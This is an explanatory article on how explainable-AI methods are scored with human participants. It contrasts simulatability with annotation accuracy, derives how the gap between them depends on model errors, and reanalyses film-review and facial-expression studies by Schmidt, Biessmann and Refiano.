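# Simulatability and annotation quality: two ways to score AI explanations with human participants

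## What do simulatability and annotation quality measure?

Simulatability and annotation quality are two scores used in explainable AI, the field that develops ways of showing why a model produced a particular output. Both judge explanations by testing them on people. An explanation often marks the words of a text or the pixels of an image that counted most towards the output. Participants look at the marked item and give an answer. Simulatability measures how well their answers match the model's output, including its mistakes, while annotation quality measures how well they match the correct label. Researchers have used both to assess transparency, but the same answer can be right by one score and wrong by the other.

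In an invented example, a movie review reads, "A brilliant cast, beautiful costumes, a wonderful score, and I walked out after an hour," and gives the film three stars out of ten. A classifier based only on which words occur labels the review positive. An explanation method highlights "brilliant", "beautiful" and "wonderful", the three words that led to that label. A participant who sees the highlighted review answers "positive". That answer is right when compared with the classifier's output, but wrong when compared with the writer's own verdict on the film.

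Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, ran an experiment of this kind on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They used real film reviews from IMDb and highlighted three words in each. Their model was a logistic regression over word counts, which is much simpler than today's language models.

The classifier's output for an item is its *prediction*. The *ground-truth label* is the answer that a study treats as correct for the item, whatever the model predicts. Schmidt and Biessmann took the label from the star rating (fewer than five stars counted as negative, more than six as positive), so a lukewarm review can have a label that a careful reader would not pick. A *highlight* is a word or pixel that an explanation method marks, or leaves visible, because the method scores it as important to the prediction. In *Quality Metrics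 for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) showed people only the pixels in a photograph of a face that ranked highest for an emotion classifier called EmoPy, and asked whether the expression was happy or angry. Both experiments are *human-in-the-loop evaluations*, meaning that the score comes from people's responses rather than from the model and the explanation alone.

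Write H for the human's answer, M for the model's prediction and Y for the ground-truth label. Over many items and participants,

simulatability = P(H = M)

annotation accuracy = P(H = Y)

and a study estimates each probability by the share of answers that match. In the example H and M are "positive" and Y is "negative", so the answer adds a hit to the first score and a miss to the second. Wherever the model is right, M and Y coincide and an answer counts the same way on both, which means that any gap between the scores comes from the model's errors.

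*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses both terms in a study of highlights for text classifiers such as BERT. It defines simulatability as how well people can replicate a model's predictions from the features marked as important, and annotation quality as how accurately people can replicate the ground-truth label from those features. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still defines simulatability in much the same way, as the degree to which someone given a model's explanations can correctly predict its outputs. The name varies more than the definition. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), for example, calls the share of items with H = M the "communication success rate".

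Two refinements are common. The first accounts for speed. Schmidt and Biessmann divide the mutual information between the answers and the key (roughly, how much one can learn about the key from the answer) by the average response time to get an *information transfer rate* in bits per second. They compute it once with M as the key and once with Y. The second refinement is a baseline without explanations. People often agree with a good classifier even without an explanation because they can read the review too, so studies compare participants who see an explanation with participants who do not. Some works reserve the word "simulatability" for the difference. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) defines it as the extra ability to predict the model's label that an explanation provides over the input alone.

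### The question and the scoring key

P(H = M) and P(H = Y) describe how a researcher marks the answers. They don't specify whether the participant was trying to give the right label or predict the classifier's output, and this affects the answers. A careful reader of the review above will answer "negative" when asked for the right label. When asked what the classifier will output, the same reader, with the same understanding of the classifier, may look at the three yellow words and answer "positive".

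In *InterroLang* (2023), a study of explanations delivered through dialogue, participants guessed what the model had predicted, and the instructions allowed for the prediction being wrong. The study scored their guesses against the model's predictions, so its question and answer key matched. It was small, with six participants, four of whom co-wrote the paper. Zafar and colleagues asked for the ground-truth label and scored answers against it, so their question and answer key also matched.

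Schmidt and Biessmann used one task for both measures. They asked workers to choose the correct sentiment for a review, without showing them the model's prediction or telling them that a model was involved. They then scored the answers against the model's predictions to measure how interpretable the model was, and against the true labels to measure how productive the workers were. If a worker saw exactly why the classifier would call a review positive but disagreed, the worker's answer would have counted against the model's interpretability.

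| Question to participants | Key: the model's prediction (M) | Key: the ground-truth label (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| "What will the model say?" | Simulatability in the full sense, as in *InterroLang* | Rare. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* comes closest, with a trained model in place of people |
| "What is the right label?" | Agreement with a model the participants may not know about, as in Schmidt and Biessmann | Annotation quality, as in Zafar and colleagues, Biessmann and Refiano, and the second scoring in Schmidt and Biessmann |

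The design in the top right cell would probably be a mistake with human participants, but *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* uses something close to it for a practical reason. The paper adds noise to its models, and under heavy noise their predictions degenerate until nothing can simulate them, so it uses the correct labels as the answer key instead.

Some studies state their question less clearly. *Proto-lm* (2023), which explains a language model's outputs by showing similar training examples, says that annotators in its no-explanation condition were "asked to make a decision", and it reports their agreement with both the model and the ground truth. The quoted phrase could mean that annotators judged the sentence themselves or that they guessed the model's output. Their agreement with the model should be called simulatability only if they were guessing its output.

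Another question fits neither row. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked 50 people whether a question-answering system built on the language model T5-base would get a question right. Their answers are scored against whether M equals Y. Participants who saw the question and the system's answer judged correctly 58.2 percent of the time, on a set where guessing gives 50 percent. When they also saw how the system answered two simpler sub-questions, they judged correctly 63.5 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues call this a simulatability experiment. It tests a prediction about the system's behaviour, but a participant can succeed without knowing which wrong answer the system will give.

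### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two other properties of explanations are easy to confuse with these scores. One is *plausibility*, which is how closely an explanation matches the reasons or features that people would choose themselves. To measure it, researchers ask people to mark the words that matter and compute the overlap with the method's highlights. In the review, most people would mark "walked out", which shares no word with the highlighted words "brilliant", "beautiful" and "wonderful", so the plausibility score would be zero. Measuring plausibility doesn't require anyone to label anything with the highlights in view, as measuring annotation quality does.

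*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. The three yellow words may be perfectly faithful to a classifier that counts words, even if they look foolish to a reader. An online account of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a related distinction between plausibility and what it calls fidelity. Comparing an explanation with human judgement measures plausibility. Measuring fidelity requires a reference determined by the data, which in practice means synthetic data built to allow only one valid rationale. DFKI warns that a model trained on real data may have learned a spurious correlation, or a valid rationale that no annotator thought of, so a poor match with human marks doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad.

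Neither P(H = M) nor P(H = Y) measures faithfulness directly. Suppose a different method highlighted "walked out" in the same review, although the classifier had ignored those words. More participants would answer "negative", so this unfaithful explanation would raise annotation accuracy and lower simulatability. Simulatability is the better guide in this case, but label leakage can inflate it. Leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the predicted label without conveying how the model reached it.

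Researchers disagree about what simulatability measures. Xie and colleagues present simulatability experiments as a way to learn how faithful explanations are, through the mental models people form. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* treats the measure as a shift from internal faithfulness towards usefulness. The second reading is safer, because people can predict a model well from an explanation that has little to do with how the model works. Terminology also varies. *The Explanation Game* judges how "plausible" an explanation is by whether it communicates successfully, which is closer to simulatability than to plausibility as defined here.

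### Where the measures came from

Researchers were testing whether people could reproduce a model's decisions before they had an agreed term for it. Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), compared formats that let participants read the model itself. According to Schmidt and Biessmann, that study measured how quickly and accurately people replicated the model's decisions, and Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec did much the same in 2016 with students and sets of rules. Schmidt and Biessmann note that both studies used skilled participants and fairly complex explanations, and they present highlights as an explanation that untrained crowd workers can understand at a glance.

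The term "simulatability" originally had a stricter meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This was one of three levels of transparency. Simulatability applied to the whole model, *decomposability* to its individual parts, and *algorithmic transparency* to its training procedure. No type of model was automatically simulatable, and a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

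Lipton put saliency maps, the image version of highlights, in the other category of his scheme, post-hoc interpretations, which may be useful without showing how a model works. So if people in a study can predict a neural network's outputs from highlighted words, the network is simulatable in the later, behavioural sense, but not necessarily in Lipton's. Both senses remain in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect them whole. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) falls between these senses. It scored simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and noted that no specific protocol existed for measuring it.

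The behavioural sense owes most to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.
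- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal stand-in, such as the sparsity of a model.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposed *forward simulation* as a form of human-grounded evaluation. A person receives an input and an explanation and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output", so answers are scored against what the model predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. The paper's reason is that, when there is no specific end task, a test should depend only on the quality of the explanation, not on whether the prediction is correct. Annotation quality fits into the scheme differently because labelling correctly is itself an end task. A study of working annotators doing their normal job would count as application-grounded, and a crowdsourced study with movie reviews is a simplified version of that.

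They also proposed *counterfactual simulation*, a term whose meaning has since changed. In the original version, participants see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, they might say which words to replace so that a classifier calls a review negative. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal instead edited the input themselves and asked participants to predict the model's output on the edited version, which scales better than having them come up with edits. Later work such as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses the term in Hase and Bansal's sense, which is now the usual one.

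### How rarely anyone runs these tests

Most explanation methods are never tested with human participants. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They removed 16 that were off topic and read the other 237. Of these, 128 (54 percent) included a human study of some kind, which is 0.7 percent of all the explainable AI papers they found.

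The 0.7 percent is probably too low. The team read only the papers that its second search found, and the word list for that search lacks "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentions a "user study" but contains none of the listed words. It would also miss the abstracts of Zafar and colleagues ("human subject studies") and Schmidt and Biessmann ("crowdsourcing experiments"). Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only raise the figure to 7 percent. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested explanations with users. The share depends heavily on which papers one counts, though even one in five is a small minority.

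Many of the studies that Suh and colleagues found measured neither simulatability nor annotation quality. Participants answered yes or no to whether an explanation seemed explainable, or chose the better of two explanations when one was plainly defective. Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part.

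## When do the two scores differ, and by how much?

Because the gap between simulatability and annotation accuracy comes entirely from the model's errors, its size depends on how many errors there are and on what people do with them. Let m be the model's accuracy, and let r be the share of its correct predictions on which people give the same answer. The errors need two more rates:

- The *follow rate on errors*, f, is the share of the model's errors on which people give the model's wrong answer.
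- The *correction rate on errors*, c, is the share of the model's errors on which people give the ground-truth label.

A participant matches the model by agreeing with a correct prediction or by following an error. A participant matches the label by agreeing with a correct prediction or by correcting an error. So

simulatability = m·r + (1 − m)·f

annotation accuracy = m·r + (1 − m)·c

The term m·r is the same in both lines, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

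simulatability − annotation accuracy = (1 − m)(f − c)

Since f and c are shares of the same items, they add up to at most 1, and f − c lies between −1 and 1. The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − m in either direction. If a model is right 98 percent of the time, the two scores differ by at most two percentage points. Zafar and colleagues relied on this when they chose to measure only annotation quality. Their models were close to perfect on the test data, so they considered simulatability "almost equivalent to annotating the ground truth". They also wanted a measure that could show when explanations lead people to follow wrong predictions blindly. These two reasons are in tension, because a near-perfect model makes very few wrong predictions to follow.

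With two classes and no "I don't know" option, anyone who doesn't follow an error corrects it, so c = 1 − f and the gap becomes (1 − m)(2f − 1). The gap is zero when people follow exactly half of the errors, so equal scores don't prove that people resist the model's mistakes. With more classes, people can also reject the model's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, which is a miss on both scores. This was possible in Schmidt and Biessmann's second task, where workers sorted books into nine categories.

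The closest published version of this relation comes from research on AI advice, where people see a model's recommendation and then decide. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define adherence as the share of decisions that match the recommendation and final accuracy as the share that match the truth. Subtracting their expression for final accuracy from the one for adherence leaves wrong adherence minus correct overriding, which equals (1 − m)(f − c). Their results apply to two-class tasks and include the full range of final accuracy possible at each level of adherence. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time and a person adheres to 70 percent of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anything from 40 to 100 percent. Those limits are 30 points either side of adherence, the same as the AI's error rate.

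Their setting doesn't test simulatability, because people who see the recommendation can match it by accepting it, without being able to predict it. The same arithmetic still applies.

### An example with 100 items

Suppose a study uses 100 items with two possible labels, and the model predicts 90 of them correctly. Without highlights, people label 72 of those 90 correctly. On the 10 items the model gets wrong, they give the model's wrong label 3 times and the correct label 7 times. Highlighting methods A and B both raise the 72 to 81, but they have opposite effects on those 10 items.

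| Condition | Correct answers where the model is right (of 90) | Errors followed (of 10) | Errors corrected (of 10) | Simulatability | Annotation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 72 | 3 | 7 | 75% | 79% |
| Method A | 81 | 8 | 2 | 89% | 83% |
| Method B | 81 | 2 | 8 | 83% | 89% |

Method A scores six points higher than method B on simulatability and six points lower on annotation accuracy. Both rankings are correct, because the two scores measure different things. In the film review from the start, A would highlight "brilliant", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and B would highlight "walked out".

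With A, people correct only two of the model's errors, compared with seven without it. Their overall annotation accuracy still rises from 79 to 83 percent because they gain nine correct answers on the items that the model gets right.

A reader can sometimes find this out from a paper that reports only totals. With two classes,

f = ½ + (simulatability − annotation accuracy) / 2(1 − m)

For A this gives ½ + 0.06/0.2, or 80 percent, which is correct. Schoeffer and colleagues offer a free tool that does the equivalent calculation for advice studies. Both scores must come from the same answers, and the estimate becomes unreliable when the model makes few errors. At 98 percent accuracy, rounding both scores to the nearest percentage point can shift the estimate of f by up to 25 points.

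### What balanced sampling does to the scores

Now suppose the researchers choose 50 items that the model gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, and people behave as before, with the same r, f and c.

| Condition | Simulatability | Annotation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 55% | 75% |
| Method A | 85% | 55% |
| Method B | 55% | 85% |

The gap between the two scores grows from 6 points to 30 for each method, because errors now make up half of the items instead of a tenth. A's effect on annotation accuracy changes from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 20. B's gain in simulatability, which had come entirely from items the model gets right, falls from 8 points to zero.

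This is a good reason to balance the items. *Evaluating Explainable AI* did so to prevent participants from succeeding by guessing the true label. A person who ignores the model and labels every item correctly would score 90 percent for simulatability on the first set of items, but only 50 percent on the balanced set.

However, the balanced scores no longer estimate what happens in ordinary use. An annotator working with this model would see one error in every ten items, and with method A would label about 83 percent of items correctly, not the 55 percent that the balanced score gives. Researchers can recover the ordinary figure by measuring r and c separately and weighting them by the model's real accuracy: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%. This works only if they sample at random within the correct and the incorrect predictions, and if people treat the model's errors the same way however common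 the errors are. The second condition is doubtful if people can see the predictions. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. If that holds more widely, f depends on m, and reweighting will give the wrong answer.

Balancing can also change what counts as success. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that was 86 percent accurate. Each participant judged 16 reviews, half of which the classifier got wrong, so its accuracy on the test items was 50 percent. Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely appropriately when their accuracy with advice beats both their own accuracy without it and the AI's. Participants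 who saw advice with highlights reached 56.3 percent. That is above the classifier's 50 percent on those items, but it says little about whether they could beat a classifier that is right 86 percent of the time. (They didn't meet the standard anyway, because their accuracy was not significantly better than before they saw the advice.)

### Gains over a condition without explanations

Most studies care about how much an explanation improves a score, so the relation needs a version for gains. If both conditions use the same items, m is the same in both, and

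gain in simulatability − gain in annotation accuracy = (1 − m)(Δf − Δc)

where Δf and Δc are the changes in the follow rate and the correction rate. In the 100-item example, A raises simulatability by 14 points and annotation accuracy by 4. The follow rate rises from 30 to 80 percent and the correction rate falls from 70 to 20, so the formula gives 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5), which is the 10-point difference. For B the gains are 8 and 10 points.

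The two gains can differ by up to 2(1 − m), twice the limit for the scores, because on the items the model gets wrong, the two rates can move in opposite directions by up to 100 points each. This weakens the argument that the choice of metric hardly matters for a very accurate model. At 98 percent accuracy, the gains could still differ by four points, which is within the range of the three to seven points by which highlights changed annotation accuracy in Zafar and colleagues' study of film reviews.

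The formula fails if the two conditions use different items. One set may contain more of the model's errors, which would change the gap between the scores even if the explanations had no effect.

### Scoring with mutual information

Schmidt and Biessmann's information transfer rate is the mutual information between the answers and the key, divided by response time. The unit of mutual information is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. For answers H and a key K, which can be either the predictions or the ground-truth labels,

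I(H; K) = Σ p(h, k) log₂ [ p(h, k) / (p(h) p(k)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of an answer h and a key label k. The numerator, p(h, k), is how often that combination occurs, and the denominator is how often it would occur if the answers were independent of the key. If the numerator and denominator are equal for every combination, the total is zero bits.

When two labels are equally common and mistakes are spread evenly between them, a participant who always matches the key scores 1 bit. One who matches 85 percent of the time scores 0.39 bits, and one who matches 55 percent of the time scores about 0.007. On the balanced items above, method A's 85 and 55 percent would therefore differ by a factor of more than fifty when converted to bits. The relation (1 − m)(f − c) holds for shares of matching answers but not for bits.

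Mutual information gives no credit for always choosing the most common label, which is a clear advantage. If 90 percent of the reviews are positive, a worker who always answers "positive" matches the key on 90 percent of them but scores zero bits.

It is also high for people who are consistently wrong. A participant who gives the opposite answer every time scores a full bit, because reversing the answers recovers the key exactly. Matching the key 15 percent of the time scores 0.39 bits, the same as matching it 85 percent of the time.

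Measuring the two scores in bits can hide the difference between them, especially on the model's errors. In a two-class task, the label of a misclassified item is always the opposite of the prediction, so on the errors alone, people's answers carry exactly as many bits about the predictions as about the labels. People who follow every error therefore get the same scores as people who correct every error. A difference appears only when the errors are pooled with the items that the model got right. The information transfer rate has the same problem, so a study that reports either measure should also give the plain match rates.

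### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice already have names for most of these quantities. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), one common definition of *appropriate reliance* is that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) adopts this definition and treats it as equivalent to decision accuracy. For two classes they are equivalent, so appropriate reliance in this sense is the same as annotation accuracy. It can also rise without people catching any more errors, as annotation accuracy did with method A.

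*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested natural-language explanations of a multimodal AI's advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it correctly 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The improvement must have come from cases where the AI was right.

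Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and counted the measures they used. Most of these measures translate directly into the notation above, but participants in these experiments saw the AI's answer.

| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 16 | P(H = Y), as in annotation accuracy |
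| Agreement fraction | 8 | P(H = M), as in simulatability |
| Over-reliance | 13 | f |
| Under-reliance | 8 | 1 − r, for two classes |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 9 | One part of c |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 10 | One part of r |

RSR and RAIR come from Schemmer and colleagues, who objected that simple follow rates don't distinguish people who switched to the model's wrong answer from people who believed it from the start. They therefore ask for an answer both before and after the advice. RSR is how often people keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong. RAIR is how often people switch from a wrong first answer when the advice is right.

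Method A shows what this adds. People using it corrected 2 of the model's 10 errors. If their first answers were right on 7 of the 10, they abandoned five correct answers and RSR is 2/7, or 29 percent. If their first answers were right on only 3, they abandoned one and RSR is 67 percent. The correction rate is 20 percent in both cases, but only in the first did the advice do much damage. (This assumes that nobody drops a wrong answer after the model has confirmed it.)

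Both measures exclude items on which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that such items can't show whether the person relied on the AI. As a result, "over-reliance" has two meanings in this literature. When a person starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, the older definition counts the case as over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues exclude it.

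In their own experiment, 199 people judged the hotel reviews. Some saw only the classifier's advice, while others also saw words highlighted by LIME, a method that removes words at random to find which ones affect the prediction. Highlights raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a borderline result (p = 0.05). RSR changed little, from 71.9 to 69.5 percent. The highlights may have persuaded people to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, but they did not help people reject bad advice.

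Asking for two answers has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement, and that people may stick to their first answer. The rates f and c need only one answer per item, so any study that records the predictions, the labels and the responses can report them.

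## What happens when the same answers are scored both ways?

Schmidt and Biessmann scored the answers in their 2019 experiment against both the model's predictions and the ground-truth labels. Highlights improved both scores. But on film reviews, the method that helped workers most also seems to have led them to repeat more of the model's mistakes.

### Choosing three words to highlight

The experiment had two tasks. In one, workers read a film review and chose "positive" or "negative". The 1,024 reviews included 128 for each star rating from one to four and from seven to ten. In the other, workers read a book's product description and chose one of nine categories. For each task, Schmidt and Biessmann trained a logistic regression, a model that gives every word a weight for each class and adds up the weights of the words in a text. The models classified about 87 percent of reviews and 86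 percent of books correctly.

Nine workers labelled each text. For each label, the worker was randomly assigned to see the text plain, with three highlights from LIME, or with three from a method called COVAR. The instructions on the task page were to give the correct label, with no mention of a model.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, here 2,500, with random words missing and runs the model on each one. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the original model's output from which words are present. The words with the highest coefficients become the highlights.

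COVAR looks instead at which words go together with which predictions across a whole set of texts. For each class k it gives every word a score:

a_k = Xᵀ ŷ_k

Here X is a table of held-out texts, with one row per text and one column per word, and ŷ_k lists the model's predictions for class k on those texts. A word scores high if it is common in texts that the model assigns to the class. To explain a review, COVAR multiplies each word's value in the review by the word's score for the predicted class and highlights the three words with the highest results.

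This formula doesn't include the model's weights, so COVAR can highlight a word that the model ignores if that word tends to occur alongside words the model uses. The reader sees three words typical of the predicted class, which makes that class easy to guess. This is close to label leakage, and it probably helps explain why COVAR did so well. COVAR was also about 53 times faster than LIME, taking 0.014 seconds per text compared with 0.75.

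### Did highlights double productivity?

| Task | Measure | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Annotation accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| | Average time per review | 8.91 s | 7.18 s | 6.66 s |
| | Bits per second, scored against predictions | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| | Bits per second, scored against true labels | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Books | Annotation accuracy | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
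| | Average time per book | 8.67 s | 8.10 s | 8.12 s |
| | Bits per second, scored against predictions | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| | Bits per second, scored against true labels | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |

Workers were faster and more accurate with highlights on both tasks. The differences in accuracy and time were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the accuracy test treats answers as independent even though several workers labelled each text. Results for individual book categories were less uniform. COVAR raised accuracy in one category from 39.9 to 54.9 percent, while LIME lowered it in another from 85.3 to 83.8 percent.

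The last two rows for each task give the information transfer rate. On film reviews, COVAR made the rate 3.6 times as high when answers were scored against the model's predictions and 2.1 times as high when they were scored against the true labels. Schmidt and Biessmann use the true labels to measure productivity, so their claim that explanations "more than doubled productivity" is based on the 2.1-fold increase for film reviews. The same comparison for books gives an increase of only 19 percent.

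The doubling also depends on counting in bits. Without highlights, workers produced about 5.3 correct review labels per minute (0.780 × 60 / 8.91). With COVAR they produced about 7.6, so an employer who pays for correct labels would see an increase of 45 percent. Bits grow faster than correct answers because a worker who is right half of the time on a two-class task scores zero bits. Going from 78 to 84.5 percent accuracy increases the bits per review by about 60 percent, and the shorter response time accounts for the rest of the doubling.

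Workers may have made some of this improvement without understanding the model. The classifier was right on 87 percent of the reviews and unaided workers on 78 percent, so anything that moved workers' answers towards the classifier's would tend to make them more accurate. The difference was larger on books, 86 percent compared with 62.

### How often did workers match the model?

Schmidt and Biessmann report agreement with the model's predictions only in bits per second, which is hard to picture. We can estimate the percentage agreement from their figures for the film reviews, though they do not do so themselves. The estimate assumes that the two classes are equally common and that workers make mistakes equally often in both directions.

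Multiplying a rate by the average time gives the bits per review. Scored against the predictions, that is 0.020 × 8.91 = 0.18 bits without highlights and 0.072 × 6.66 = 0.48 bits with COVAR. Under the two assumptions, the bits depend only on p, the share of answers that match the key:

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the first column below. The same calculation for the true labels can be checked against the accuracy the paper reports.

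| Condition | Agreement with predictions (estimated) | Annotation accuracy (estimated) | Annotation accuracy (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 74% | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| LIME | 82% | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| COVAR | 88% | 85.4% | 84.5% |

The accuracy estimates are all slightly high, by about one point at most. Workers' accuracy differed between positive and negative reviews. With COVAR, they were right on 92.4 percent of positive reviews but only 76.8 percent of negative ones. The agreement estimates may be off by a similar amount.

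Workers matched the true label more often than they matched the model when they saw no highlights, but the reverse was true with COVAR. If the model was right on 87 percent of these reviews, workers gave its wrong answer on roughly 35 percent of its errors without highlights, 50 percent with LIME and 60 to 65 percent with COVAR. On the reviews the model got right, agreement rose from about 80 to 92 percent. Overall accuracy went up even though workers caught fewer errors, because the model got far more reviews right than wrong.

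The follow rates are less certain than the agreement figures because they depend on the model's 87 percent accuracy, which was measured on the full test set of 25,000 reviews. The model may have been more or less accurate on the 1,024 reviews that workers saw. A different accuracy would change the follow rates, but not the finding that COVAR raised them from below half to above half.

### The trust coefficient

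Schmidt and Biessmann wanted a number that would reveal when people trust a model too much. They divide the information transfer rate for the model's predictions by the rate for the true labels:

T = ITR(predictions) / ITR(true labels)

A coefficient above one means that the answers carry more information about the model's predictions than about the truth. On film reviews the coefficient was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR. The paper concludes that COVAR biased workers towards the model's predictions even when those were wrong, and the estimated follow rates are consistent with this. On books the coefficient hardly changed, from 0.946 without highlights to 0.956 with LIME and 0.959 with COVAR.

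According to the paper, the coefficient captures both label agreement and the time that people spend on their decisions. People who are sceptical of a wrong prediction may take longer over it, and this should lower the coefficient. But if both rates come from the same trials, they have the same average time t, and it cancels:

T = [I(H; M) / t] / [I(H; Y) / t] = I(H; M) / I(H; Y)

If every worker took twice as long and gave the same answers, both rates would halve and T would stay the same. Extra time can affect T only by changing the answers. A researcher who wants to know whether people slow down on items the model gets wrong should report response times for those items separately.

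A coefficient just below one can also mean that people copied many of the model's mistakes. In a two-class task with balanced classes and errors, T equals one when people follow half of the model's mistakes. By the estimate above, workers who saw LIME explanations copied about half of them, although Schmidt and Biessmann interpreted the coefficient of 0.961 as a sign that workers did not tend to copy the model's mistakes.

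The coefficient also depends on the model's accuracy. For method A in the earlier example, T would be about 1.5 on the first 100 items and more than 50 on the balanced set, even though people followed 80 percent of the model's errors on both. Comparing coefficients makes sense only for the same model on the same items. The follow rate on errors doesn't depend on accuracy in this way.

One of the published trust coefficients is hard to explain. As a check, Schmidt and Biessmann ran a separate experiment with books in which they highlighted random words. The information transfer rate was 4.5 percent lower than without highlights, as expected if random highlights are mildly distracting. But the trust coefficient was 0.673, far below the 0.946 for plain text. Random words carry no information about the model, so highlighting them shouldn't change the coefficient much. If the 4.5 percent is relative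 to the rate of 0.156 in the main experiment, a coefficient of 0.673 would imply a rate of about 0.22 against the true labels, higher than with COVAR. Some difference between the two experiments seems a more likely cause than the random highlighting.

### Angry and happy faces

A second experiment from the same research group used images, and here the model did much worse than the people. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) gives the full account of the study of faces that they published in shorter form in 2021. They recruited 62 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them only the pixels of each face that ranked highest for the emotion classifier EmoPy. Participants could answer "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know".

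Each sequence began with 5 percent of the pixels and ended with 60 percent, in ten steps. There were ten photographs and three explanation methods, so each participant gave 300 answers in about ten minutes. The three methods all work backwards through the network from its output to the pixels:

- *Gradient* measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.
- *Layerwise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the output score among the units in the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.
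- *Guided backpropagation* computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero.

Guided backpropagation gave the highest annotation accuracy, followed by LRP and then gradient. The differences were largest when around 15 percent of the pixels were visible, partly because guided backpropagation made participants more willing to answer. At 6 percent, participants chose "I don't know" in 1,197 of 1,860 trials. Between 6 and 15 percent, they answered almost twice as often with guided backpropagation as with gradient. Above 45 percent, everyone recognised the expressions whichever method had chosen the pixels.

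EmoPy did far worse, with an average F1 score of 0.59. This score combines the share of each kind of face that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that kind. EmoPy classified about 59 percent of the 114 available photographs correctly. Since 69 of them were happy, a program that always answered "happiness" would have been right 61 percent of the time. Biessmann and Refiano describe the model as competitive with the state of the art on this task and point out that all three methods had to explain the same model. Still, its predictions showed little skill for an explanation to reveal.

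With most of the pixels visible, people were always right and the model was right about 60 percent of the time, so their answers would have matched the model's predictions only when the model was right. The same answers would have scored 100 percent for annotation accuracy and about 60 percent for simulatability, which is not much better than guessing between two options.

Biessmann and Refiano also looked at participants' answers on faces the model got wrong. With 6 to 19 percent of the pixels visible, participants tended to give the model's wrong answer more often under guided backpropagation than under the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a harmful side effect of intuitive explanations, much like the effect of COVAR on film reviews. The 2021 version leaves out this analysis.

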